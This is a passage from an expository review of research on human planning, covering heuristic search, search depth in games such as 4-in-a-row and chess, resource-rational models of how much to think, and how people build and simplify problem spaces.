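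### Using a stored value for the rest

A planner who stops at some depth still has to judge the position reached there. A person can simulate a few steps and then use a value learned from past experience for everything after them. Researchers call this *plan-until-habit*. With two simulated steps, the value of a sequence is

V = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · V_stored

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that the person expects from the two steps, V_stored is the learned value of the state they lead to, and γ is the discount rate.

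Suppose that in the blocked-road example the bridge is ten minutes from the first junction and the rest of the drive normally takes another ten. A commuter could simulate the road only as far as the bridge, then add a stored value of −10 for the rest of the drive to the −10 for getting there. The total is still −20, so the bridge road seems better than the ring road at −30. A commuter who simulates one step further finds the barrier and takes the ring road. Both have a model of the roads, but the radio news changes the plan only if the simulation reaches the part of the model that the news affects.

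Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, propose that the planner should extend a branch only when the extra information could change its choice and the expected gain outweighs the time spent. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B seems to be worth 8. If another step of simulation would reveal that B is worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability, the planner would choose B in the first case and A in the second, for an expected value of ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12. Choosing A now would yield 10, so the expected gain from the extra step is 2. If the step could reveal only that B is worth 9 or 7, the planner would choose A either way and gain nothing from the step.

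In simulations, this rule leads to shallower planning under time pressure and a gradual shift to habit with practice. In an earlier experiment, Keramati and colleagues found that people combine planning with habitual values and that time pressure changes how deeply they plan.

The six-box experiment fits less well with the idea that stored values stand in for pruned parts of the search tree. When people were in one particular box with one move left, about 40% of the time they took a loss of 20 instead of a gain of 20 to reach a box that often led to the gain of 140. They could no longer collect that gain, so the box's past value was affecting their choice. But the model did not improve when Huys and colleagues used these learned values in place of the pruned parts of the tree. In that task, the stored values seem to have influenced choices separately from the search.

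### Working backwards from the goal

All the methods so far start from the present state. When the goal is clear, a person can instead start from the goal and ask what stands in the way, as in means-ends analysis. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* (Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a model that predicts individual moves in Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars back and forth on a crowded six-by-six board until a red car can leave on the right.

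Suppose Car 1 blocks the red car. Moving Car 1 down one square, down two squares or up two squares would clear the way. Any one of these is enough, so the subgoal "clear Car 1" is an OR node. Cars 2 and 3 block the upward move and both have to be cleared first, so that move is an AND node. The tree continues until it reaches moves that the player can make immediately. It contains only moves that help remove an obstacle.

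The model has one parameter, the probability of giving up at each subgoal and moving at random, which averaged 0.07 across the 42 participants. In the example, an average player gets past the first two subgoals with probability 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.86. The model divides this probability equally among the three ways of moving Car 1, so each has a probability of about 0.29.

Participants chose moves from the tree about 80% of the time when they were far from a solution and 90% when they were close. The 90% figure is stronger evidence for the model, because near the solution the tree contains only a small share of the legal moves. The model also predicted moves better than an alternative in which players move at random until they are close enough to see the solution. That alternative is weak, and outperforming it does not rule out a forward search guided by good estimates of which positions are promising.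 Obstacles are also easy to see in Rush Hour. In the Game of 24, where they are harder to see, people seldom mentioned subgoals.

### Several heuristics in one model

The most detailed test of heuristic search in people uses 4-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns to place pieces on a board of four by nine squares, and the first to get four in a line wins. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions. The model of van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chooses a move as follows:

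1. Overlook some features of the board at random, as a player might through inattention.
2. Estimate the value of a position by counting the remaining features, such as partly completed lines, multiplying each count by a weight and adding the results. Add some random noise.
3. Estimate the position after each possible move in this way, and prune the moves with low values.
4. Follow the line of play that now looks best for both sides, and extend it by one move.
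5. Update the values of the earlier moves and repeat from step 3, until the search stops at random. Then play the move with the highest value.

In *best-first search*, the model always extends the move that currently looks best. For example, Black may have two candidate moves that seem to be worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first and finds three replies for White, which leave Black with 5.2, 4.8 or 0.3. White would choose the last, so the value of Black's move falls from 2.3 to 0.3. The other candidate, at 1.8, is now better, so the model extends it next.

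Because so much of this is random, no simple formula gives the probability of a move. The researchers instead run the model repeatedly on the same position until it makes the player's move. The more runs this takes, the less probable the move was. They then adjust the weights, the noise, the size of the tree, the pruning threshold and the rate of oversights to fit each player.

In games among 40 people, the model predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had held back from the fitting. A random guess would be right 5% of the time with 20 squares free. Although the researchers had fitted the model only to moves, its predictions also correlated with how long players thought (0.35 on average) and, in ten other people, with where they looked (0.54).

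Van Opheusden and colleagues compared the model with 22 alternatives. A good fit required board features, tree search and oversights. Pruning is not on that list, so the results are stronger evidence that players search a tree than that they prune it in this particular way. It is also unclear how much of the remaining 59% any model could predict. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) estimates that limit with neural networks trained on a very large number of games. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, comparisons with such networks have since led to additions to the model, including a bias in how people open the game.

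### What changes with practice

Thirty people played 4-in-a-row against computer opponents over five sessions. Their strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The feature weights became slightly worse, which lowered the players' strength by about 7 points.

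The estimated planning depth rose by about one move over the five sessions. Players also moved faster, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the increase. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth rose by about 0.9 moves over their first 100 games. Their feature weights improved too, perhaps because they had started with worse weights than the laboratory players.

The model's estimates of changes in depth are more trustworthy than its estimates of depth itself. It estimates that players search four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report. The model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. Searching deeper doesn't guarantee better play. When the time limit rose from 5 to 20 seconds a move, another 30 people searched about 0.6 moves deeper, by the model's estimate, but played no better. The model suggests that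 they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search.

These estimates apply to people who have practised. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) represents an expert with a version of the same model that searches about five moves deep. In the model it proposes for first-time players, people search less deeply and judge positions more simply.

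### Do chess experts search more deeply or recognise more?

Psychologists have argued about search depth in chess since 1946, when de Groot asked players to think aloud. He found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, all of whom used progressive deepening. But after a brief look at a position, the stronger players could put more pieces back in the right places.

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the memory test and added scrambled positions. Players reconstructed realistic positions better than scrambled ones, so Chase and Simon proposed that players store familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) describes a later version of this theory, in which experts also store larger patterns with slots for details and link them to typical moves. An expert who recognises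 a pattern may think of a good move with little search.

Memory tests show that experts recognise more patterns, but not how much this contributes to their choice of moves. Other researchers have tried to disrupt search directly, by limiting players' time or making them count backwards as they played. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that these disruptions affected experts more than novices, as one would expect if experts rely more on search. But this inference holds only if time pressure and distraction leave pattern recognition intact, which is doubtful if recognition also takes attention.

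Direct comparisons also disagree, with some studies finding that experts search more deeply than novices and others finding no difference. Estimates vary widely even for the best players. Eluchans and colleagues cite classical studies in which top players looked ahead 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average, and another in which grandmasters averaged 13.8. One compromise is that novices become experts by searching more deeply, while experts become grandmasters by recognising more patterns.

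The 4-in-a-row results suggest another way to combine recognition and search. In a memory test with 38 people, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues think that a player who recognises these features quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search more deeply. If so, an experiment that treats recognition and search as alternatives is separating two parts of the same skill.

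In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that 4-in-a-row players search more deeply as they improve, but describe the game as relatively simple. Its simplicity limits what researchers can infer from it about chess, where many useful features are not obvious and take years to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect knowledge of such features to matter more in chess. Chess still has no model that follows a person's search step by step, so nobody can yet say how much of a grandmaster's advantage comes from depth of search and how much from knowledge, as van Opheusden and colleagues did for those 90 points.

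## Do people search for the optimal path?

Estimates of search depth show how far ahead people look, but not what they are trying to find. A chess player who looks five moves ahead may be searching for the best move, may play the first move that seems safe, or may want the best move but stop once more thought is unlikely to help. These are different accounts of planning, though they often predict the same choices.

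### Three claims and how to tell them apart

In two papers, published in 1955 and 1956, Simon argued that people satisfice rather than find the best path. In the first, someone selling a house sets a lowest acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. This minimum can rise when good offers are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. In the second, an animal looks for scattered heaps of food and can see only a short way ahead. Simon argued that it can survive by a very simple rule, without comparing all the paths it might take.

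The third claim is that people plan as well as their limited time, memory and computation allow, which researchers call *resource rationality*. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe it as deriving behaviour from the mental operations available to people and the time and effort these take.

Suppose a commuter has to be at work in 30 minutes and can think of three routes, which take 28, 24 and 18 minutes and come to mind in that order. Someone who always finds the best path takes the 18-minute route. A satisficer takes the 28-minute route because it is the first that is good enough, but would have taken the 18-minute route if it had come to mind first. A resource-rational commuter considers another route only if the time it is likely to save is worth the effort of considering it.

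Satisficing can be resource-rational. Suppose each new option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, and each look at a new option carries a 2-point penalty. If the best option so far is worth r, the next one is better with probability (100 − r)/100, and when it is better, it is better by (100 − r)/2 on average. Another look therefore gains an average of (100 − r)²/200 before the penalty. This equals 2 when r = 80, so the best policy is to take the first option worth 80 or more. If the penalty is 8 points, the best standard falls to 60. An observer can distinguish a satisficer with a fixed standard of 80 from a resource-rational planner only by changing the penalty or the range of options.

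| Change in the situation | Always finds the best path | Satisfices with a fixed standard | Is resource-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options come to mind in a different order | Same choice | May choose differently | May choose differently |
| Each look costs more | Same choice | Same choice | Looks at fewer options |
| More is at stake | Same choice | Same choice, if the standard rises in proportion | Looks at more options |
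| One option is far ahead of the rest | Still checks the rest | Stops only if the option meets the standard | Stops sooner |

### Do people find the best path?

The evidence most favourable to the first claim comes from *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer, 2018), which adapted Tolman's blocked mazes for people. Participants used arrow keys to cross a four-by-seven grid and earned 100 points for reaching the goal. They lost one point for most moves, but usually lost more for entering a few particular cells, in one case 75 points on four visits out of five. The screen showed neither these losses nor the obstacles, so participants had to learn them by moving around. The shortest route was often not the best. From one starting cell in the first experiment, the best route took nine moves and was worth 90.4 points on average, while two seven-move routes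 were worth only 50 and 34.8.

After 120 practice trials, participants played 20 trials for money. All 19 people in the first experiment usually chose the best path, as did 30 of 36 in the second and 30 of 32 in the third. The researchers then blocked the best path on a third of the trials, which participants discovered only when they reached the obstruction. In the first experiment, 17 of the 19 usually took the best detour. In the second, which had five routes instead of three, 27 of the 36 did so, and seven others settled on the next best. In the third, the start and goal also varied during the test, and five people who could find the best path when it was open failed to find the best detour.

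The criterion for "usually" is lenient. A participant met it by taking the best path on at least 15 of the 20 paid trials, or the best detour on at least 10 of 13 blocked trials. The researchers had also excluded one person from the first experiment for not taking the best path at the end of practice.

People did worst where the best path was long. In one problem, they could reach the goal in two moves with an expected loss of 17.2 points, or in ten moves with an expected loss of 13.8. As a group, they did worse than chance on this problem in the first paid block, but by the test most were taking the long route. At one cent a point, the difference was about three cents, so the short route was the better choice for anyone willing to give up a few cents to avoid eight extra moves.

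Fakhari and colleagues fitted twelve models to the practice trials and compared how well they predicted the test. For each leading model, they reported an *exceedance probability*, the probability that it describes more people than any other model. Model-based reinforcement learning had the highest probability in the second and third experiments, at 0.57 and 1.00. In the first and simplest experiment, a model that relies on stored predictions of which cells usually come next and searches for the shortest route had the highest, at 0.68. A hybrid of stored predictions and model-based learning had described much of the practice data best, but it predicted the detours poorly.

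These results are good evidence that people can use what they know about a place to replan. They are weaker evidence that people look for the best path, because none of the twelve models stops at a good-enough route or penalises computation. The winning model also includes a discount rate, so it can underweight later losses.

People look less like optimal planners in unfamiliar places. In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave people a new maze on every trial and asked them to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. Players could see the walls, but the exit was under one of the black tiles, each equally likely to hide it. The tiles formed rooms, and a whole room became visible when the player came within sight of it.

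For each room that a player could visit next, the researchers calculated a cost:

cost = s + p · e + γ · (1 − p) · (cost of the best room to visit after it)

Here, s is the number of steps to the room, p is the probability that the exit is in it, and e is the average number of steps from the room to the exit if the exit is there. With γ = 1, the formula gives the expected length of the whole search, and the optimal planner chooses the room that minimises it. The researchers represented a limited planning horizon by setting γ below 1, so that later steps count for less.

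Two mazes illustrate the effect of discounting. Each had a long room and a compact room, both with six tiles and five steps away. Suppose an exit in the long room is on average 3.5 steps away once the player has opened that room, an exit in the compact room is 1.5 steps away, and walking between the rooms takes ten steps. Opening the long room first then takes an average of 5 + ½ × 3.5 + ½ × (10 + 1.5) = 12.5 steps, and opening the compact room first takes 5 + ½ × 1.5 + ½ × (10 + 3.5) = 12.5, so both orders are equally good for an optimal planner. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the totals become 11.35 and 11.15, which favours opening the compact room first. In the experiment, 71% of people opened the compact room first in one maze and 68% did so in the other.

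That preference is evidence for a limited horizon, but it did not make searches longer on average. Other mazes offered a small room nearby and a larger one further away that was at least as good a first choice. Pilot participants had chosen the nearer room more often than an optimal planner would, so the researchers built 23 of the 40 mazes in their first experiment around this choice. Across the 116 participants, people's choices of first room correlated at 0.49 with the predictions of the optimal planner and at 0.81 with those of a planner that discounts later steps and estimates the number of tiles only roughly.

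In a second experiment, 100 people searched mazes of four to ten rooms. One-step rules, which look only one room ahead, could not distinguish between the first options in these mazes. Models that plan ahead again predicted choices better than one-step rules, by a wider margin than in the first experiment. People whose choices implied less discounting spent longer on their first move and less time on later ones, which suggests that the discount rate reflects how much they planned in advance.

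The results also differed from person to person. *Planning ahead in spatial search*, an earlier account of the maze task, reports that the optimal planner best described only a few people. Most were closer to planners that discounted the future, misjudged probabilities or did both. Six of the eight strategies compared best described at least one person.

Practice probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks, because the grid stayed the same for more than a hundred trials while each maze was new. The measures also differed. A person could be classed as optimal in the grid while choosing a worse path a quarter of the time, but every such choice in the maze search counts against an optimal model. It is therefore safer to assume that people take the best path on a familiar commute than on a first visit to a city.

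People can find very good solutions without searching for the best one. In the travelling-salesperson problem, the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a map and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, and checking one per second would take almost two billion years. Hélie and Pizlo report in *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence?* that people draw a tour close to the shortest in about a minute, and that 60 cities take them about three minutes. Because their time grows in proportion to the number of cities, they cannot be searching exhaustively. People seem to simplify the map first, and they struggle when the distances don't follow the geometry of a map.

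### Planning as a decision about computation

Missing the best path is not a mistake if finding it would have cost more than it was worth. To make this precise, researchers treat planning as a sequence of decisions about what to think about, and describe these decisions as a Markov decision process of their own:

- A state is what the planner currently believes about the value of each plan.
- An action is either to inspect one more step of a plan or to stop and carry out the plan that looks best.
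- Each inspection has a cost, λ. On stopping, the planner receives the expected value of the chosen plan.

The planner aims to maximise the expected value of the chosen plan minus λ times the number of inspections. The *value of computation* is how much an inspection is expected to improve the final choice.

Suppose plan A is worth 5, and plan B is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0, so its expected value is 4. A planner who doesn't inspect B chooses A and gets 5. A planner who inspects B chooses it if it is worth 8 and chooses A if B is worth 0, which gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5 on average. Inspecting B therefore adds 1.5. If the time and effort of inspecting subtract 1, the planner ends up with 5.5 on average and should inspect. If they subtract 2, the planner would end up with 4.5 and should take A without inspecting, although B would have been better half the time. If the plans' values were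 ten times as large and inspecting took the same time and effort, it would add 15 and be worth doing in either case.

This is the comparison behind Sezener and colleagues' rule for extending a branch. But judging each inspection separately can go wrong, because one inspection may be useful only if another follows it. Suppose A is worth 50 and B consists of two unknown steps, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 30. Inspecting only the first step cannot change the choice, because even if it is worth 30, B's expected worth is only 45. A planner who inspects the first step, and the second only if the first is worth 30, will find a quarter of the time that B is worth 60. Choosing B then gains 10 over A, or 2.5 on average. This planner makes 1.5 inspections on average, so subtracting 1 for each inspection leaves a net gain of 1, which a planner who judges each inspection separately would miss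 by never making the first.

### Watching people inspect their options

This model is hard to test because mental inspections are invisible. Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) made them visible by hiding the rewards in a route-planning game and recording which ones people clicked on before they moved. In the first experiment, 95 people steered a cartoon spider through three moves in a web. Each place in the web added or subtracted 5 or 10 points, with all four amounts equally likely. Clicking on a place revealed its amount, and a three-second wait after each click stood in for the effort of thinking. People could click only on places next to the start or next to one they had already revealed.

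The researchers could calculate the highest expected score for any number of clicks. People earned about 0.9 points less per trial than this, and 4.9 points more than random clicking would have earned. They clicked on the path that currently looked best 81.5% of the time, compared with 51.7% for a random clicker. The optimal planner did so between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click, so best-first search is close to the best way to plan in this setting.

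A more direct test of satisficing is when people stopped clicking. A satisficer with a fixed standard stops once one path is good enough, however close the next best path is. The optimal planner in this game relies mainly on the best path's lead over the next best, because further clicks are unlikely to change the choice when the lead is large. People responded to both the value of the best path and its lead. On a common scale, the lead had about twice as much effect as the value for people, but almost five times as much for the optimal planner. People were therefore not pure satisficers, but they made less use of the lead than they should have.

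Callaway and colleagues compared the optimal planner with 48 heuristic planners, which combined three search orders with four ways of limiting the search, including satisficing, pruning and depth limits. The optimal planner best predicted the group's clicks, but it nearly tied with best-first search when the models were compared for each individual. The optimal planner was the best model for 45 people, some form of best-first search for 41, and another model for nine.

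A close match in one setting might mean only that people have a habit that happens to suit it. The second experiment, with 298 people, therefore varied where the large gains and losses lay on four separate five-step paths. If only the first step of a path can bring a large gain or loss, the best plan is to check the first step of every path. If only the last step can, it is better to follow one path to its end before trying another. If any step can, it is best to keep following whichever path looks most promising. People's clicks shifted in the same way. The optimal planner predicted people better in the first two conditions, but when any step could bring a large gain or loss, it did worse than a heuristic planner that searched best-first and stopped when one path had a clear lead.

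In the third experiment, 291 people could click on any place at any time. When the largest amounts were at the end of the routes, people tended to look there first and work backwards, as the model predicted. But when the amounts were equally large everywhere, they kept to a forward order more than the model did. They clicked on a place whose predecessor they had already revealed 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the optimal planner. This bias lowered their scores very little, since a planner that only searched forwards scored almost as well as the optimal one.

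In the fourth experiment, 93 people planned a road trip between two cities and typed the names of cities on the way to see what a hotel there cost. They again showed a forward bias, breaking the forward order in only 7.2% of their searches, and were more likely to break it when doing so was more useful. The optimal planner predicted their searches best after the researchers added a forward bias to it. Without it, a heuristic that checks all the nearest cities first did better.

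Across the four experiments, the optimal planner beat the heuristics in seven of eight settings. Some of its advantage came from a better rule for stopping, which takes account of all the amounts that might still be hidden. With a similar rule added, the heuristic planners improved substantially and beat the optimal planner in two settings.

The experiments also made planning easier than it normally is. Each revealed amount stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to remember it, and each action always led to the same place. A click supplied a new fact, whereas someone solving the Tower of Hanoi already has all the facts and has to work out what follows from them. The bias towards forward search still suggests that people brought habits from ordinary planning, since the third and fourth experiments did nothing to encourage that bias.

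The results also leave open how people manage to plan so well. Moving the spider involves only 17 states, but choosing what to inspect involves more than four billion, so nobody could solve that problem exactly before starting. The obvious shortcut of judging one click at a time scored badly and predicted people's behaviour badly. People may instead learn good strategies through practice, but Callaway and colleagues could not explain how they could learn them so quickly.

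### Thinking time in chess

Chess offers a test outside the laboratory, with players who practise for years and have limited time to think. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) examined about 12.5 million online games to see whether players think longer when thinking is more useful.

For each position, the chess program Stockfish chose a move after a very shallow search, to a depth of one, and again after a search to a depth of 15. The benefit of thinking was the difference in quality between the two moves. If a player can recapture a piece, both searches will probably find the same move, and further thought gains nothing. In another position, the obvious capture may lose the game a few moves later, so further thought helps a great deal.

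Players spent more time on positions where deeper search helped more, and this relationship was stronger among better players. It was also stronger when the researchers estimated the benefit using what a player could know before thinking. Nobody can know what a deep search will find without doing it, so a resource-rational player has to rely on signs that a position is worth the time.

Stockfish picks the same move as human players 35% to 40% of the time, although it searches differently from a person. The best model of 4-in-a-row predicts players' moves in that game with similar success. Averaging over millions of positions should also remove many of Stockfish's peculiarities. A more serious problem is that positions where deep search is useful may have other features that slow players down, such as more plausible moves. The study is also better evidence that players adjust their thinking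 in the right direction than that they adjust it by the right amount.

The result also does not imply that players calculate the value of thinking. Russek and colleagues point out that theories of this kind describe how to allocate effort well, and that players could approximate this with simple rules. For example, an experienced player may just have learned to think longer when a king is under attack.

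### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

A common objection to resource rationality is that a researcher can always find a cost that makes a choice optimal. In the example with plans A and B, not inspecting B is optimal if an inspection costs more than 1.5, and inspecting it is optimal if an inspection costs less. The objection is correct about this choice, because either action fits the theory.

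It is less damaging when the same cost has to account for many choices. Suppose A is always worth 5 and B is always expected to be worth 4, but the uncertainty about B varies:

| B is equally likely to be worth | Average gain from inspecting B |
|---|---|
| 6 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 or 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 or −2 | 2.5 |

Someone who pays 2 per inspection should inspect B only in the last case. No fixed cost can explain why someone would regularly inspect B in the first case but not in the last. Apart from the quantities describing people's errors, the cost of a click was the only important quantity that Callaway and colleagues had to fit in their model. They tested the model on choices held out from the fitting, and it predicted how the order of clicks would change between settings.

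The objection still applies to the forward bias. The original model did not predict this bias, so the researchers added it and suggested that imagining events out of order takes extra effort. With enough additions like this, the theory could accommodate almost any result. But the bias also appeared in the hotel task, which looked quite different, so it was not specific to one set of data.

Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, allowed for five costs in the same kind of clicking task, including one for looking further into the future. This model explained people's clicks better than simpler models did, but a model with five adjustable costs can fit much more behaviour than a model with one. Felso therefore ran an experiment that changed people's planning costs, and found that the method could reliably recover differences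 in the cost of looking ahead for around 70% of participants.

If these costs were stable traits, they might also predict how people plan in daily life. Felso found that they did not predict people's answers to questionnaires about planning, life satisfaction and psychiatric symptoms, although exploratory analyses showed a few small correlations. This may be partly because people do not always know or admit how little they plan. Still, costs estimated from clicks are not yet a good basis for predicting how the same person will plan a career or a holiday.

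A better answer to the objection is to measure the costs or limits separately, before using them to explain behaviour. Russek and colleagues did this for chess. Many earlier studies assumed that the cost of time equals the average reward a person could earn in that time. That assumption does not fit a chess player, who wants to checkmate the opponent before the clock runs out. The researchers instead measured what clock time is worth in online games, and a simple model with that cost reproduced the general pattern of players' thinking times.

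MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* (2025) describes an experiment by Mahdi Ramadan, Cheng Tang and colleagues. About 150 volunteers had to work out which of four paths a hidden ball had taken through a maze, using sounds that played when it reached two junctions. The researchers first tested how accurately each volunteer could judge intervals of a few hundred milliseconds. They used this limit to predict the errors that the volunteer would make with each of several strategies, such as tracking all four paths at once.

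The strategy that best matched every volunteer was to commit to one direction at the first junction and sometimes go back to reconsider when the next sound came at the wrong time. People went back more often if they remembered the sounds well enough for it to help. The researchers also trained artificial neural networks on the task. A network without restrictions tracked the ball perfectly, but networks that could not follow all the paths at once developed strategies like those of the volunteers. Because the timing test came first, the researchers could not choose each person's timing limit afterwards to fit the strategy. But the volunteers were inferring where a ball had gone, not choosing their own route, so the experiment supports the general idea of resource rationality more directly than it supports any particular account of planning.

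## Where does the problem space come from?

Before searching, a solver must decide, knowingly or not, what counts as a state, a move and a solution. In 1971 Simon and Newell admitted they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people do this. They took the problem space as given in their theory, and one of their own examples shows how much this leaves out.

A tennis club is planning a knockout tournament for 109 players and wants to hold as few matches as possible. One problem space contains every possible draw, and there are far too many to search. But each match eliminates one player, and 108 must be eliminated to leave a winner, so every draw takes exactly 108 matches. Someone who thinks of counting the remaining players does not need to search the draws.

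Simon and Newell thought that most cases are less extreme than this, but that a good choice of problem space often reduces search by orders of magnitude.

Newell and Simon listed six kinds of information that could help someone build a problem space. The instructions describe the task, and the solver may remember a space from the same task or a similar one. The solver may also know general methods, such as means-ends analysis, and ways of combining the instructions with other knowledge. Work on the problem may also suggest a better space. In the letter-for-digit puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, for example, the layout of the sum makes people think of arithmetic.

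Simon and Newell inferred most of this by comparing the problem spaces people used with the information those people had. Nobody had yet observed a person building a problem space. But a program by Tom Williams could read simplified rules for a card or board game and then play it legally, if not well. It showed that instructions and some general knowledge about cards and boards can be enough to build a problem space, but not that people use them in the same way.

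### When the first space contains no solution

In the nine-dot problem, the solver has to draw four straight lines through a three-by-three square of dots without lifting the pen. This is possible only if some lines extend beyond the square. According to Ohlsson, people new to the problem draw almost all their lines inside the square, and far more of them horizontally or vertically than diagonally. The rules don't require either preference, and Ohlsson thinks existing theories of how people transfer knowledge between tasks cannot explain these preferences.

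People working on *insight problems* like this one sometimes make steady progress, get stuck, and then suddenly think of a new option. Heuristic search does not explain why they get stuck or how they recover. Ohlsson proposes that they get stuck because their first perception of the problem leads to a space with no solution in it. Perceiving the problem differently changes the starting state, which may bring to mind actions they had not considered.

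In another insight problem, a person must tie together two strings that hang from a ceiling, too far apart for the person to hold one and reach the other. The room contains a pair of pliers. The solution is to tie the pliers to one string and set it swinging, but people tend to think only of the usual uses of pliers. Swinging them is possible from the start, so it belongs to the task environment, but it is missing from the solver's problem space.

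Simon thought that search could explain such changes too. In 1990 he and Craig Kaplan studied the mutilated chessboard, a board with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Most people begin by trying arrangements, of which there are a great many. But the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no.

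Kaplan and Simon argued that people find this proof by searching among representations of the problem. One heuristic is to look for whatever stays the same across failed attempts, which here is that the last two uncovered squares always have the same colour. Participants whose boards had the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares solved the problem faster than those with blank boards.

That result fits both accounts, because the words could guide a search among representations or change how people see the board. Kaplan and Simon's account at least suggests where a new representation might come from. But a search among representations needs its own space, and the account doesn't fully explain where that space comes from. Looking for features that stay constant helps only if the solver has already noticed the relevant one.

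### When nobody supplies the goal

In the laboratory, the experimenter tells people what the goal is. Ohlsson points out that outside the laboratory, people facing the same situation may set themselves different goals. An astronomer whose observations don't fit circular orbits can try to reconcile the two or to find out what shape the orbits are. These goals require different problem spaces, and a theory of search cannot predict which goal the astronomer will choose.

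*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) studies how people invent goals. The researchers asked participants to make up single-player games with a score, and represented each game as a small program that awards points. They then built a model that generates new such programs. Human evaluators could not distinguish the model's games from people's when the model stayed close to the types of game people had invented.

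This suggests that a reward function can describe a goal someone has made up. But the participants had to produce a game with a score, which made their goals unusually precise. Someone deciding what to do after retirement has no such instruction and may not know what would count as success.

### Leaving out parts of the problem

A less drastic way to change a problem space is to ignore some of the details. Simon and Newell had seen people do this in logic, where they would disregard the connectives in an expression while they worked out a rough plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, developed a theory of which details a planner should keep. They call a simplified version of a problem a *construal*, and they measure its worth as follows:

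value of a construal = U(π) − C

Here π is the best plan according to the construal, U(π) is how well that plan works in the real task, and C is the number of causes and effects in the construal. In the researchers' mazes, each step lowers U(π) by 1, and C is the number of obstacles the planner takes into account.

Suppose a maze has two corridors. The left one would take 10 steps, but obstacle A blocks its far end. The right one takes 14 steps and passes close to obstacle B, which is not in the way.

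| Obstacles in the construal | Corridor chosen | Result in the real maze | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Stuck at A | Very low |
| B | Left | Stuck at A | Very low |
| A | Right | 14 steps | −14 − 1 = −15 |
| A and B | Right | 14 steps | −14 − 2 = −16 |

The best construal contains only obstacle A, so the planner has to think about A, which is far from the chosen route, and can ignore B, which is right beside it. This makes the theory testable, because someone who only noticed things near the route would remember B better than A.

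In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include, even when the obstacles disappeared before people started moving the dot.

People may misjudge what they were aware of, so the researchers also tested memory. They designed mazes with obstacles like A, which affect the choice of route but are far from the best route. After each maze, 78 people saw two possible obstacles and had to say which had been there. The model predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were.

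Two control groups did not have to plan. One saw the same patterns for as long as the planners had, but did an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of crumbs along the planners' routes. After the researchers controlled for what both groups remembered, the model still helped predict what the planners remembered. Looking at a maze and moving through it therefore cannot fully explain the results.

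People might instead search the full maze and remember the obstacles they happen to meet. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors, including measures from heuristic search and simple distances. Their experiments used nine measures of attention, some based on which hidden obstacles people chose to reveal with the mouse. For every measure, leaving out the construal model worsened the predictions either the most or the second most of any predictor.

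These results are good evidence that people represent mazes selectively, but weaker evidence that they select optimally, since a simpler rule might favour many of the same obstacles. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 possible construals, and Ho and colleagues found the best one by making a plan for each. Choosing a construal this way would take a person far more effort than planning with the full maze. The researchers do not claim that people do this, and they leave open how people find good construals.

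Their more detailed model lets the planner revise the construal while planning. This is more realistic, but it makes the theory harder to tell apart from search, because a planner who adds an obstacle after imagining running into it is doing something very similar to searching the maze and discovering what blocks the way.

### Dividing a problem into subgoals

A planner can also keep all the details and divide the problem into parts. In the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, a solver can plan three moves to get the two smaller discs onto B, one to move the large disc, and three to finish. Planning these parts separately leaves at most 27 + 3 + 27 = 57 sequences to consider, compared with 2,187 for all seven moves together.

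Subgoals also reduce the load on memory. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, simulated planners with a 10% chance of losing their place at each step. A planner who imagines seven separate steps reaches the end 48% of the time. One who treats them as two familiar routines, and jumps straight to the outcome of each, gets there 81% of the time. A planner may also know how a routine will turn out without being able to predict its details, as when a chess player knows the chance of beating a particular opponent but not how the game will go.

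Poor subgoals can be worse than none. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated an agent learning to find its way through four connected rooms. It learned faster than an agent with no subgoals if it already knew how to reach the doorways, but more slowly if it knew how to reach the corners instead.

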